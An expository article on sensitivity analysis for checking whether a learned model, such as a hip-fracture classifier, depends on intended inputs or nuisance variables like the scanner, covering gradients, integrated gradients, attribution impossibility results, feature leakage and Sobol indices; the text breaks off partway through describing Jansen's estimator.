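# Sensitivity analysis for checking whether a learned model depends on its intended inputs or on nuisance variation

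## What does it mean for a model to depend on an input?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's output responds to changes in its inputs. Engineers and environmental scientists developed much of it for computer simulations, but it applies equally to a model learned from data. The analyst changes something about the input, runs the model again, and measures how much the output changes. One use is to check what a model's good results depend on. A network that finds fractures in X-rays should respond to the bone and not to the make of the X-ray machine, but it could achieve high accuracy on test images by relying on either.

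Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, ran into exactly this problem. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and built a fracture classifier on top of Inception-v3, an image network with weights learned from everyday photographs. On held-out radiographs the classifier reached an AUC of 0.78. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fracture above a randomly chosen non-fracture, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.)

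The researchers then used the same model but changed the test set, keeping every fracture and varying how they chose the non-fractures for comparison. The AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen non-fractures and 0.76 with non-fractures matched on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they matched on all the patient variables, which added body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), and the model could not distinguish broken hips from intact ones.

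The ordinary test set did not reveal this because it came from the same hospitals as the training set and carried the same associations. Those associations were so strong that a model given only the hospital variables and no image predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the model given the radiograph. The collapse is not inevitable, since a hip-fracture model from Adelaide kept an AUC of 0.99 in a similar matching exercise, although that exercise matched on fewer variables.

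Later accounts state the finding more strongly than the experiment supports, because it did not isolate the scanner's effect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite the New York network as one that "relied on the scanner type". But the last step balanced the scanner together with the other hospital variables. The earlier drop to 0.67 is also ambiguous, because matching on symptoms happened to even out the odds of fracture on the two most-used machines. Nobody altered the scanner's imprint on a radiograph to see whether the score changed.

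### Three claims that sound alike

"The model depends on the scanner" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The first is functional dependence: the output changes, for at least some setting of the other inputs, when this input alone changes. Write the model as $f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and let $x_{-i}$ stand for every input except $x_i$. Then $f$ functionally depends on $x_i$ if there are two values $a$ and $b$, and some $x_{-i}$, such that

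$$f(a, x_{-i}) \neq f(b, x_{-i}).$$

This is a claim about how the model computes its output, so its truth doesn't depend on how often the values $a$ and $b$ occur or what they occur with.

A model's output is statistically associated with an input $x_i$ if the distribution of the output across a population differs with the value of $x_i$. Association therefore depends on the population as well as the model, and it can exist without functional dependence. Suppose a model responds only to the fracture line, and the emergency department, which sees more fractures, has its own scanner. Scores from that scanner will run higher, though X-raying the same patient on another machine would not change the score. Functional dependence can also exist without association. Suppose two inputs are set to $+1$ or $-1$ by separate fair coin tosses, and the output is their product. Flipping either input always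 flips the output, yet the output is statistically independent of each input. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed that in a toy model of language, a word feature can correlate with a label that is invariant to interventions on the feature, and can fail to correlate with a label that is sensitive to them.

A factor is decodable if a second model, a probe, can recover it from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output). The New York team could distinguish their two most common scanner models using the image features, with an AUC of 1.00. Inception-v3 had computed those features with weights trained on everyday photographs, before any fracture labels were used. The probe's result shows that the scanner's identity was available to the fracture classifier, but not whether the classifier used it.

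Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, said it was unclear how to establish that a model uses what it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, have since measured both. A patient's sex could be decoded from frozen image features with an AUC of 0.942, but when they subtracted the part of the features that predicts sex linearly and retrained the classifier for chest findings, the classifier's AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it produced the largest drop, 0.018. They rightly call their measure associational, because it compares two classifiers, one fitted with the signal and one without, rather than changing the signal under a fixed classifier.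 The subtraction also removes only linear information, so a small neural network could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97.

A factor can also affect the output when a probe can barely decode it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count shapes in simple synthetic images, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying the activations at a single object's location changed the predicted count, though linear probes decoded the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying activations had no effect. This is one small model on one artificial task, but one case is enough to show that neither decodability nor causal influence implies the other.

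Changing an input and rerunning the model, a form of sensitivity analysis, tests the first claim, functional dependence. Most people who worry that a fracture detector depends on the scanner have this claim in mind.

### What makes an input a nuisance

An intended input is an input or factor that the task's designers want the output to depend on. A nuisance varies in the data but should not affect the output. A nuisance becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data and the model learns to use it.

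The words "want" and "should" in those definitions express judgments that a dataset cannot supply. Correlation with the label does not settle them, because, as Eisenstein points out, nearly every input feature correlates with the label to some degree. Another option is to call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both follow the moon, though altering the tide would not light the sky. This definition is hard to apply to a training set because we cannot go back and intervene on the world the data came from. We can intervene on the trained model at any time, so experiments can establish whether it functionally depends on an input, but the judgment that this dependence is unwelcome has to come from elsewhere.

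The distinction between intended inputs and nuisance variation comes from knowledge of the task. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as a feature that encodes the output but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data. Their example is a hospital's tag on a hand radiograph used to estimate the patient's age. They leave the final decision about whether a signal is spurious to domain experts. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist in which clinicians flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may accompany it because of workflow, equipment or institutional habit, such as an instrument that surgeons use mainly at one stage of a disease. Developers then examine how the model behaves when those variables change.

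Even experts need to know how a model will be used before they can say whether an input is intended or a nuisance. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system that reads radiographs without a human may well benefit from picking up a patient's age or the urgency of the order. If the same system gives a score to a radiologist who already knows the age and urgency, the radiologist will count that evidence twice. Age is then a nuisance, even though the model and data haven't changed. The researchers simulated the double counting by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but it comes from information that would have been harmless or even useful in the autonomous system.

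### Four choices behind every sensitivity figure

Suppose everyone agrees that the scanner is a nuisance, and an auditor wants to report a number for how sensitive the fracture model is to it. The auditor first has to settle four things.

One choice is which factor to vary. The model's literal inputs are pixels, and no single pixel represents the scanner. The auditor can perturb single pixels, features computed from the image, or a property such as brightness that changes every pixel together. A model may hardly respond to any one pixel and still respond strongly when the whole image brightens. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) allows any variable quantity in a system to be the input, including the settings of the training procedure, so the method does not determine which factor to vary.

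The audit distribution, the set of inputs over which sensitivity is measured and how often each occurs, matters just as much. If every radiograph in the audit comes from one machine, differences between scanners cannot affect the result. If the audit pairs patients with machines that would never be used to scan them, the result may describe behaviour that would never occur in a hospital. Scholbeck and colleagues note that some analysts accept such artificial inputs because the model's response to them is still part of its behaviour, but Scholbeck and colleagues doubt the value of explaining a model where it reflects nothing real. This disagreement matters especially when the intended input and the nuisance are correlated.

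How much a model appears to depend on an input also varies with which output is measured. Many classifiers compute a raw score, the logit, and convert it into a probability, which a threshold turns into a decision. With a threshold of one half, a nuisance that moves the logit from 8 to 10 moves the probability from 0.9997 to 0.99995 and does not change the decision. The same two-unit shift from −1 to 1 moves the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 and reverses the decision. An auditor can also track the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, but the loss depends on the label as well as the output, so a shortcut that pushes the output toward the right answer lowers it.

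Finally, the auditor must decide how large a change in the output matters. Exactly zero is a poor standard for a neural network, because almost every pixel has some path to the output. The auditor needs a tolerance, which must be based on how the model is used. Sensitivity analysts call the question an analysis is meant to answer its "setting". Two such settings are factor prioritization, which means finding the most important inputs, and factor fixing, which means finding inputs so unimportant that they could be frozen at any value. A nuisance check is closer to factor fixing, since the auditor hopes the scanner is an input that could be frozen.

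### Local and global analysis

Local analysis measures how a model responds to small changes around a single input. The analyst changes one factor slightly, holds the others fixed and records the change in the output, usually as a partial derivative. This takes little extra computation for a neural network, because the software that trains it already computes derivatives. The result applies only to the input tested, such as one patient's radiograph, and may be quite different for the next patient.

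Global analysis treats the inputs as random variables, varies them together across the whole audit distribution and summarizes how the output responds. It can detect a factor that acts only in combination with another, which a small change around one baseline can miss. It requires many more runs of the model, and the analyst must also choose a measure, because global sensitivity has no single definition. Some measures divide up the variance of the output, others average its squared slopes, and others compare whole output distributions.

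In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) suggest 1905 as a starting date, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure for non-linear relations between two variables. Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments followed in the 1920s and 1930s. In the 1970s, chemists were applying a method based on Fourier analysis to computer models. In 1993, the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced the variance-based indices that now dominate global analysis, and the first international conference on global methods met in 1995. Engineering and environmental science are the most common fields in the 16,513 publications that Tarantola and colleagues surveyed, and medicine is rare. Only about a fifth of the work uses global methods, and most practitioners still vary one factor at a time.

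Machine learning developed mostly apart from sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues trace a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, which breaks a function into contributions from single inputs, pairs and larger groups. Sobol' built his indices on it, and machine-learning researchers later redeveloped the approach under the name of partial dependence. Sensitivity analysts also measured the importance of groups of inputs for decades before the idea caught on in machine learning. The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists machine learning among the field's untapped applications. Applying sensitivity analysis to learned models takes some work, because their inputs tend to be correlated, whereas a hydrologist's simulation has named parameters that one can often set independently. A factor like "the scanner" is also not one of the learned model's inputs.

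### A running example

A model with three inputs is enough to show how the measures differ:

$$f = s + 0.5\,n\,c$$

Here $s$ is the intended signal, such as visible evidence of a fracture, and $n$ is the nuisance, a scanner setting. The context variable $c$ is something the model may legitimately use, such as the patient's age relative to the average. We assume all three are independent standard normal variables, though data from real hospitals would rarely satisfy the independence assumption.

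The scanner setting $n$ affects the output only by changing how much the context $c$ counts, and in which direction. For a patient with $c = 2$, raising $n$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, as much as one standard deviation of the real signal. The same change lowers the output by 1 for a patient with $c = -2$ and has no effect for a patient with $c = 0$. The model therefore functionally depends on $n$.

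The correlation between $n$ and the output is nevertheless zero. Both variables have mean zero, so their covariance is

$$E[nf] = E[ns] + 0.5\,E[n^2 c] = 0 + 0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot 0 = 0.$$

The output is still associated with the scanner setting through its variance, which is $1 + 0.25n^2$ at a fixed setting $n$. The variance is 1 at $n = 0$ and 2 at $n = 2$. But the average output is zero at every setting, so an auditor who compared only average scores from different scanners would conclude that the scanner made no difference.

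## What does a gradient say about dependence on a nuisance?

The partial derivative of a model $f$ with respect to an input $x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x_i + h,\, x_{-i}) - f(x_i,\, x_{-i})}{h}$$

The gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, is the list of these slopes for all the inputs. If the slope for $x_i$ is nonzero at one point, some small change to $x_i$ alone changes the output, so the model functionally depends on $x_i$. A slope of zero at one point does not show that the model is independent of $x_i$, because the output may still respond to a larger change, or to the same change at another point.

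A nuisance such as the scanner alters many pixels together, so the auditor needs the slope along that combined change. If $v_i$ is the amount by which pixel $i$ changes per unit of the nuisance, this slope is the directional derivative

$$D_v f(x) = \sum_i v_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

When the whole image brightens evenly, every $v_i$ is 1. Suppose a radiograph has 100,000 pixels and the output has a slope of 0.0001 for each of them. No single pixel looks important, but the slope along brightness is 10. The reverse can happen in a network that compares neighbouring pixels, where large slopes of opposite sign cancel when everything brightens at once. A saliency map, which shows the slope for each pixel, can therefore mislead an auditor who is checking whether the output depends on brightness. The formula also works for directions among a network's internal activations, including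 those that researchers associate with a concept.

An auditor could estimate the slopes by nudging one pixel at a time, but that takes 100,000 extra runs of the model. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, gives all of them in one backward pass. Consider a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_k a_k\,\phi(z_k)$ with $z_k = \sum_i w_{ki} x_i + b_k$, where the $w_{ki}$ and $a_k$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. By the chain rule,

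$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k a_k\,\phi'(z_k)\,w_{ki}.$$

The factor $a_k\,\phi'(z_k)$ is the same for every input pixel, so the software computes it once per hidden unit and reuses it. In a deeper network, it repeats this step layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels.

The size of a slope depends on the units of the input. If a model's score rises by 0.002 for each unit of brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, the same model has a slope of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), who describe the *NeuralSens* software package for computing these derivatives in neural networks, therefore advise users to normalize the inputs first. Multiplying each slope by the input's standard deviation has the same effect. For a nuisance, the relevant range is the one it covers in the audit distribution. If two scanners differ by 40 units of brightness, the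 slope of 0.002 predicts a change of 0.08 in the score, which the auditor can compare with the tolerance.

### Zero slopes in a model that uses the nuisance

In the running example, $f = s + 0.5\,n\,c$, the slope with respect to the scanner setting $n$ is $0.5c$. The slope is zero for a patient with $c = 0$, so an auditor who examined only that patient would miss the dependence. Averaging the slope over more patients does not help, because the positive slopes where $c > 0$ cancel the negative ones where $c < 0$.

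When positive and negative slopes cancel in the average, their standard deviation can still show that the model depends on the input. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a small network on simulated data in which the output was $X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus noise, and a third input, $X_3$, had no effect. The average slope was close to zero for both $X_1$ and $X_3$, but the standard deviation of the slopes was about 2 for $X_1$ and only 0.03 for $X_3$. In the running example, the standard deviation for $n$ is 0.5. Averaging the squares of the slopes also prevents cancellation, and one family of global measures does this.

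Saturation is harder to notice. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(10n)$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a probability. At $n = 1$ the output is 0.99995 and the slope is

$$10 \times 0.99995 \times 0.000045 \approx 0.00045.$$

Moving $n$ to −1 takes the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so this model depends only on the nuisance. The output is steep only near $n = 0$, where its slope is 2.5. If one scanner always gives $n = 1$ and the other always gives $n = -1$, the slope is tiny for every radiograph in the dataset, so looking at more patients or the spread of their slopes will not reveal the problem.

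### Integrated gradients

The method of integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes along the whole route from a reference input to the input of interest. The analyst picks a baseline $u$, moves in a straight line from $u$ to $x$, averages the slope along the way and multiplies by the distance that the input moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; u) = (x_i - u_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(u + \alpha(x - u)\big)\, d\alpha$$

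For $\mathrm{sigmoid}(10n)$ at $n = 1$ with a baseline of −1, the route crosses the steep region and the result is 0.9999, the full difference between the two outputs. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(u)$, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that plain gradients lack this property. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) approximates the integral with 50 steps, which takes 50 times as long as computing a single gradient.

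The attribution depends on the baseline. For the same model and input, changing the baseline from −1 to 0 gives an attribution of 0.5, and changing it to 0.9 gives less than 0.0001. Common baselines include an input of all zeros, the population average and a blurred copy of the image. If the baseline is an all-black image, the factor $x_i - u_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a dark border receives no attribution even if the model identifies the scanner from it.

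*AGOP as Explanation* warns that integrated gradients can fail when inputs multiply each other, as $n$ and $c$ do in the running example. With all-zero baselines, the method splits the product term equally between the two inputs, so the attribution to $n$ is $0.25\,n\,c$. For a patient with $n = 0$ and $c = 2$, the attribution to the scanner setting $n$ is therefore zero, although the ordinary slope with respect to $n$ is 1.

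For a nuisance check, the most informative baseline would be the same patient's image from the other scanner, with everything else unchanged. If the auditor can set the input $n$ separately, only $n$ changes along the path from the baseline to the image, and the integral reduces to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. The auditor can get this difference by running the model twice, without computing gradients.

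### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, an attribution near zero does not in general justify concluding that a feature has no effect. People often draw this conclusion. For example, the paper quotes a study of clinical trials that used values close to zero to decide which eligibility criteria did not matter.

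The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output changes or stays flat when feature $j$ moves within some distance $\delta$ of its present value, and decides by applying a rule to the attribution alone. By the theorem, the rule's lowest detection rate across models that respond is no higher than its highest false-alarm rate across models that stay flat, so its worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a coin toss that ignores the attribution.

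Integrated gradients can give the same attribution to two models that behave differently near the input. For example, let the model be $f(n) = n^2$, with the input at $n = 1$ and the baseline at −1. The attribution is $f(1) - f(-1) = 0$. A constant model also gets 0, even though $f$ has a slope of 2 at the input. The general proof works in the same way. For a model that depends on one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline. Whatever the model's behaviour near $x$, we can keep it fixed and obtain any attribution by changing the outputs far from $x$, which changes the average.

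The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, as an all-black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, satisfy this second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them the attributions do recover the model's behaviour.

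These are worst-case guarantees about behaviour near $x$. They do not affect the integrated-gradients result for $\mathrm{sigmoid}(10n)$, which correctly measures the difference between the input and a distant baseline. They also do not establish whether trained networks resemble the constructed counterexamples.

On the second point, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result for the simple family $f(x) = ax^m - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For ground truth, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output varied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on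 the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. However, the image experiments treated single pixels as features, and few nuisances in practice consist of one pixel.

They also show that the plain gradient works for small enough changes, since a derivative measures how the output responds to them. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times with the feature altered. This method has a guarantee if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, but it takes a lot of computation. In their example, a watermark occupies ten pixels, and detecting a 1% change in the output when those pixels change by 5% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90%.

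### Which output to differentiate

Differentiating the logit instead of the probability also avoids saturation and takes less computation. The logit of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(10n)$ is $10n$, so its slope is 10 everywhere. Researchers still commonly use logits for this purpose. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) takes the gradient of the logit for the predicted class.

With one logit per class, however, a new problem appears. Such classifiers turn their logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

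$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything. The loss and its gradient also stay the same, so training on the loss alone does not favor either version.

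Differentiating a single logit can miss a classifier's dependence on a nuisance or suggest dependence where there is none. If the two logits are $f_1 = s$ and $f_2 = -n$, the probability of the first class is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(s + n)$. This probability depends on the nuisance $n$ as much as on the signal $s$, but the slope of $f_1$ with respect to $n$ is zero. If the logits are instead $f_1 = s + 100n$ and $f_2 = 100n$, each has a slope of 100 with respect to $n$, but the probabilities do not depend on $n$. A nonzero slope proves functional dependence only for the output that the auditor differentiated.

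The difference between two logits does not have this problem, because the added function cancels. Neither does the single logit of a yes-or-no classifier with a sigmoid output, because the probability determines it completely. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could in principle produce networks with identical outputs and very different logit gradients. Neither result shows how often ordinary training produces misleading logits.

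The gradient of a loss can change a lot when the loss itself barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss never moves by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Pizarroso and colleagues claim that any network which predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives, whatever its structure or training. The ripple is a counterexample, because it shows that two functions can be nearly equal and still have very different slopes. A large slope can also come from a change in the loss that is too small to matter, so the auditor still has to test an input change of realistic size.

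Saliency maps often pick out the object in a photograph, even though logit gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a classifier's logits implicitly describe how likely each image is within its class, and the gradients reflect this description. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bringing the implicit description closer to the real images in some networks and pushing it away in others. Gradients from the first group were better at finding pixels that they could replace without hurting accuracy, and gradients from the second group were worse. If they are right, a saliency map centred on the bone may reflect what fracture images look like as well as what the classifier uses to tell them apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can.

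### Feature leakage

A saliency map rests on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a method they call DiffROAR. They trained a network, ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients, and made two new datasets. One kept only the top-ranked share of each image's pixels and the other kept only the bottom-ranked share, with the remaining pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy of the network trained on bottom-ranked pixels from that of the network trained on top-ranked pixels. The difference should be positive if the assumption holds, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

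Simple fully connected networks passed on photographs of house numbers but did no better than random rankings on pictures of clothing. ResNets, a standard type of image network, did worse than random on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. When less than 40% of the pixels remained, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Networks trained adversarially, to withstand small worst-case changes to their inputs, gave positive results on all four datasets.

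DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The new network might also learn from the pattern of deleted pixels. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent record of which features a network relies on in real photographs, so they built a dataset in which they knew which features those were.

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two square blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other holds a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block left nearly all their predictions unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was at the top of every image,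 the gradients highlighted only the digit.

They call this effect feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image highlights places where other images carry the signal. They also prove that it can occur in an idealized case where the input consists of $d$ blocks and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. A network with one infinitely wide hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin while its gradient is equally large in all $d/2$ of those blocks and zero in the rest. Networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on inputs of ten blocks, behaved the same way, with equal gradients on all five blocks that could hold the signal.

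The network has to respond to a digit wherever one appears, so its output depends on the pixels in both blocks. The gradient correctly reflects this, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the lines in the uninformative block produced this particular prediction. An auditor who sees large gradients on a hospital's tag faces the same ambiguity, because the tag may lie where fractures appear in other radiographs. Editing the tag and rerunning the model would show whether the prediction depends on the tag.

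*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also found substantial leakage on BlockMNIST with integrated gradients, and reduced it markedly by correcting the network with a single cleaned example. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why adversarial training, the apparent cure for leakage, makes saliency maps cleaner. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that in the limit of large networks, plentiful data and weak attacks, a close relative of adversarial training penalizes the sum of the absolute slopes, which tends to drive many slopes to zero. This accounts for the sparsity of the maps, but sparse maps can still highlight the wrong place.

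More robustness does not always make gradients look more sensible. Shah and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training kept increasing the DiffROAR score. But *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), which measured how closely gradients match the visual structure of the data, found that the match was best at an intermediate level of robustness and declined beyond it.

Some researchers now treat saliency maps only as supporting evidence. *ConwayNet* (2026) describes image networks with built-in lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours. In the convolutional version, gradients were 4 to 14 times larger per pixel on the object than off it. Part of that difference came from the inhibition itself, which responds most near the strokes of a digit whatever the network has learned, so the ratio alone does not establish that the network relies on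 the object. The paper's main evidence of reliance is therefore a test that uses no gradients.

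## How do global measures divide a model's variation among its inputs?

A gradient describes how a model responds near one radiograph. To summarize its response across a whole hospital, an auditor can vary every input over the audit distribution, measure the variance of the output, and calculate how much comes from each input. Sobol' designed his indices for this purpose. We assume that the inputs are independent, because dependence makes their contributions hard to separate.

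### Splitting the function and its variance

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for "analysis of variance") writes the model as a sum of pieces, with one piece for each set of inputs. It is also called the Hoeffding-Sobol decomposition. The starting piece is a constant, the average output $f_0 = E[f]$. To find the piece that belongs to $x_i$ alone, called its main effect, hold $x_i$ fixed, average the output over all the other inputs, and subtract $f_0$:

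$$f_i(x_i) = E[f \mid x_i] - f_0$$

For a pair, hold both inputs fixed, average over the rest, and subtract everything already accounted for:

$$f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = E[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0$$

This piece is the interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$, the part of their joint effect that their main effects do not explain. The pieces for larger sets of inputs are defined the same way. The piece for all $d$ inputs is whatever remains, so the pieces add up exactly to $f$.

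In the running example, $f = s + 0.5\,n\,c$, the average output is 0. With $s$ fixed, $nc$ averages to zero, so the main effect of $s$ is $s$. With the scanner setting $n$ fixed, $s$ and $c$ both average to zero, so $n$ has no main effect, and neither does $c$. With $n$ and $c$ both fixed, the average output is $0.5\,n\,c$, which is their interaction because neither has a main effect. Every other piece is zero.

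The pieces depend on the audit distribution as well as the model. Suppose the auditor samples older patients, so that $c$ has a mean of 1 and still a variance of 1. Averaging the same model over $c$ now leaves $0.5n$, so the scanner has a main effect, and the interaction becomes $0.5\,n(c-1)$.

To turn the sum of pieces into a sum of variances, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, square both sides, subtract $f_0^2$ and take expectations. The cross terms vanish. Each piece averages to zero over any one of its inputs, and of any two different pieces, at least one contains an input that the other lacks. Because the inputs are independent, averaging over that input makes the product of the two pieces zero. What remains is

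$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Var}(f_{ij}) + \dots + \mathrm{Var}(f_{1 \dots d}).$$

For the running example, the variance is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. With $d$ inputs there are $2^d - 1$ terms, which is 7 for three inputs and more than a million for twenty. Iooss and Lemaître (2014) say in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* that with many inputs, analysts in practice compute only two numbers for each.

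### First-order and total indices

The first-order index is the share of the output variance that comes from an input's main effect:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The total index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, adds up the shares of all the pieces that contain $x_i$. With independent inputs, this is the same as holding all the other inputs fixed, measuring how much the output still varies with $x_i$, and averaging the result:

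$$T_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

With $s$ and $c$ fixed, the variance that comes from $n$ is $0.25c^2$. This averages 0.25, and dividing by 1.25 gives a total index of 0.2. The full set of indices is:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Signal $s$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scanner setting $n$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Context $c$ | 0 | 0.2 |

The first-order indices leave out the interaction, so they add up to only 0.8. The total indices add up to 1.2 because they count the interaction twice, once for $n$ and once for $c$.

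An auditor who looked only at the first-order index would wrongly conclude that the scanner had no influence. Comparing average scores from different scanners leads to the same mistake, because $E[f \mid n]$ is the average score at setting $n$.

Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, prove that an input's total index also equals the loss in $R^2$, the share of variance explained, when the best possible predictor of the output is built without that input. In the running example, the best prediction without $n$ is $s$, which explains 80% of the variance, so the loss is 0.2.

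### Why the total index suits a nuisance

When inputs are independent, an input's total index is zero if and only if the output does not functionally depend on that input. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, call this the zero-independence property. It follows from the second formula for $T_i$, which uses an average of variances. Variances cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if they are all zero, except at combinations of inputs with zero probability. The output then stays the same when $x_i$ changes, whatever the other inputs are.

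The first-order index lacks this property because it averages over the other inputs before it measures any variation. A positive first-order index shows that the model depends on the nuisance, but an index of zero can mean either that the model ignores the nuisance or that it responds in opposite directions for different patients that cancel out on average. This ambiguity matters most because the auditor hopes to find no dependence.

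Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the same two uses in engineering. Analysts use first-order indices to rank important inputs, and total indices to decide which inputs they can hold constant. But even a total index of exactly zero applies only to the audit distribution, and when inputs are correlated, the usual total index can be zero for an input the model depends on.

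### Jansen's estimator

The definition of the total index seems to require a separate variance for every setting of the other inputs. In 1999 Jansen published a simpler way to estimate it, based on redrawing one input. Let $x'$ be a copy of $x$ in which only $x_i$ has a fresh, independent value. Then

$$T_i = \frac{E\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The 2 is there because two independent draws from a distribution with variance $V$ differ by $2V$ in mean square. The procedure is:

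1. Draw $N$ cases from the audit distribution and run the model on each.
2. In each case, replace $x_i$ with a fresh draw from its own distribution, leave everything else alone, and run the model again.
3. Square the change in the output for each case, average the squares and halve the result.
4. Divide by the variance of the $N$ original outputs.

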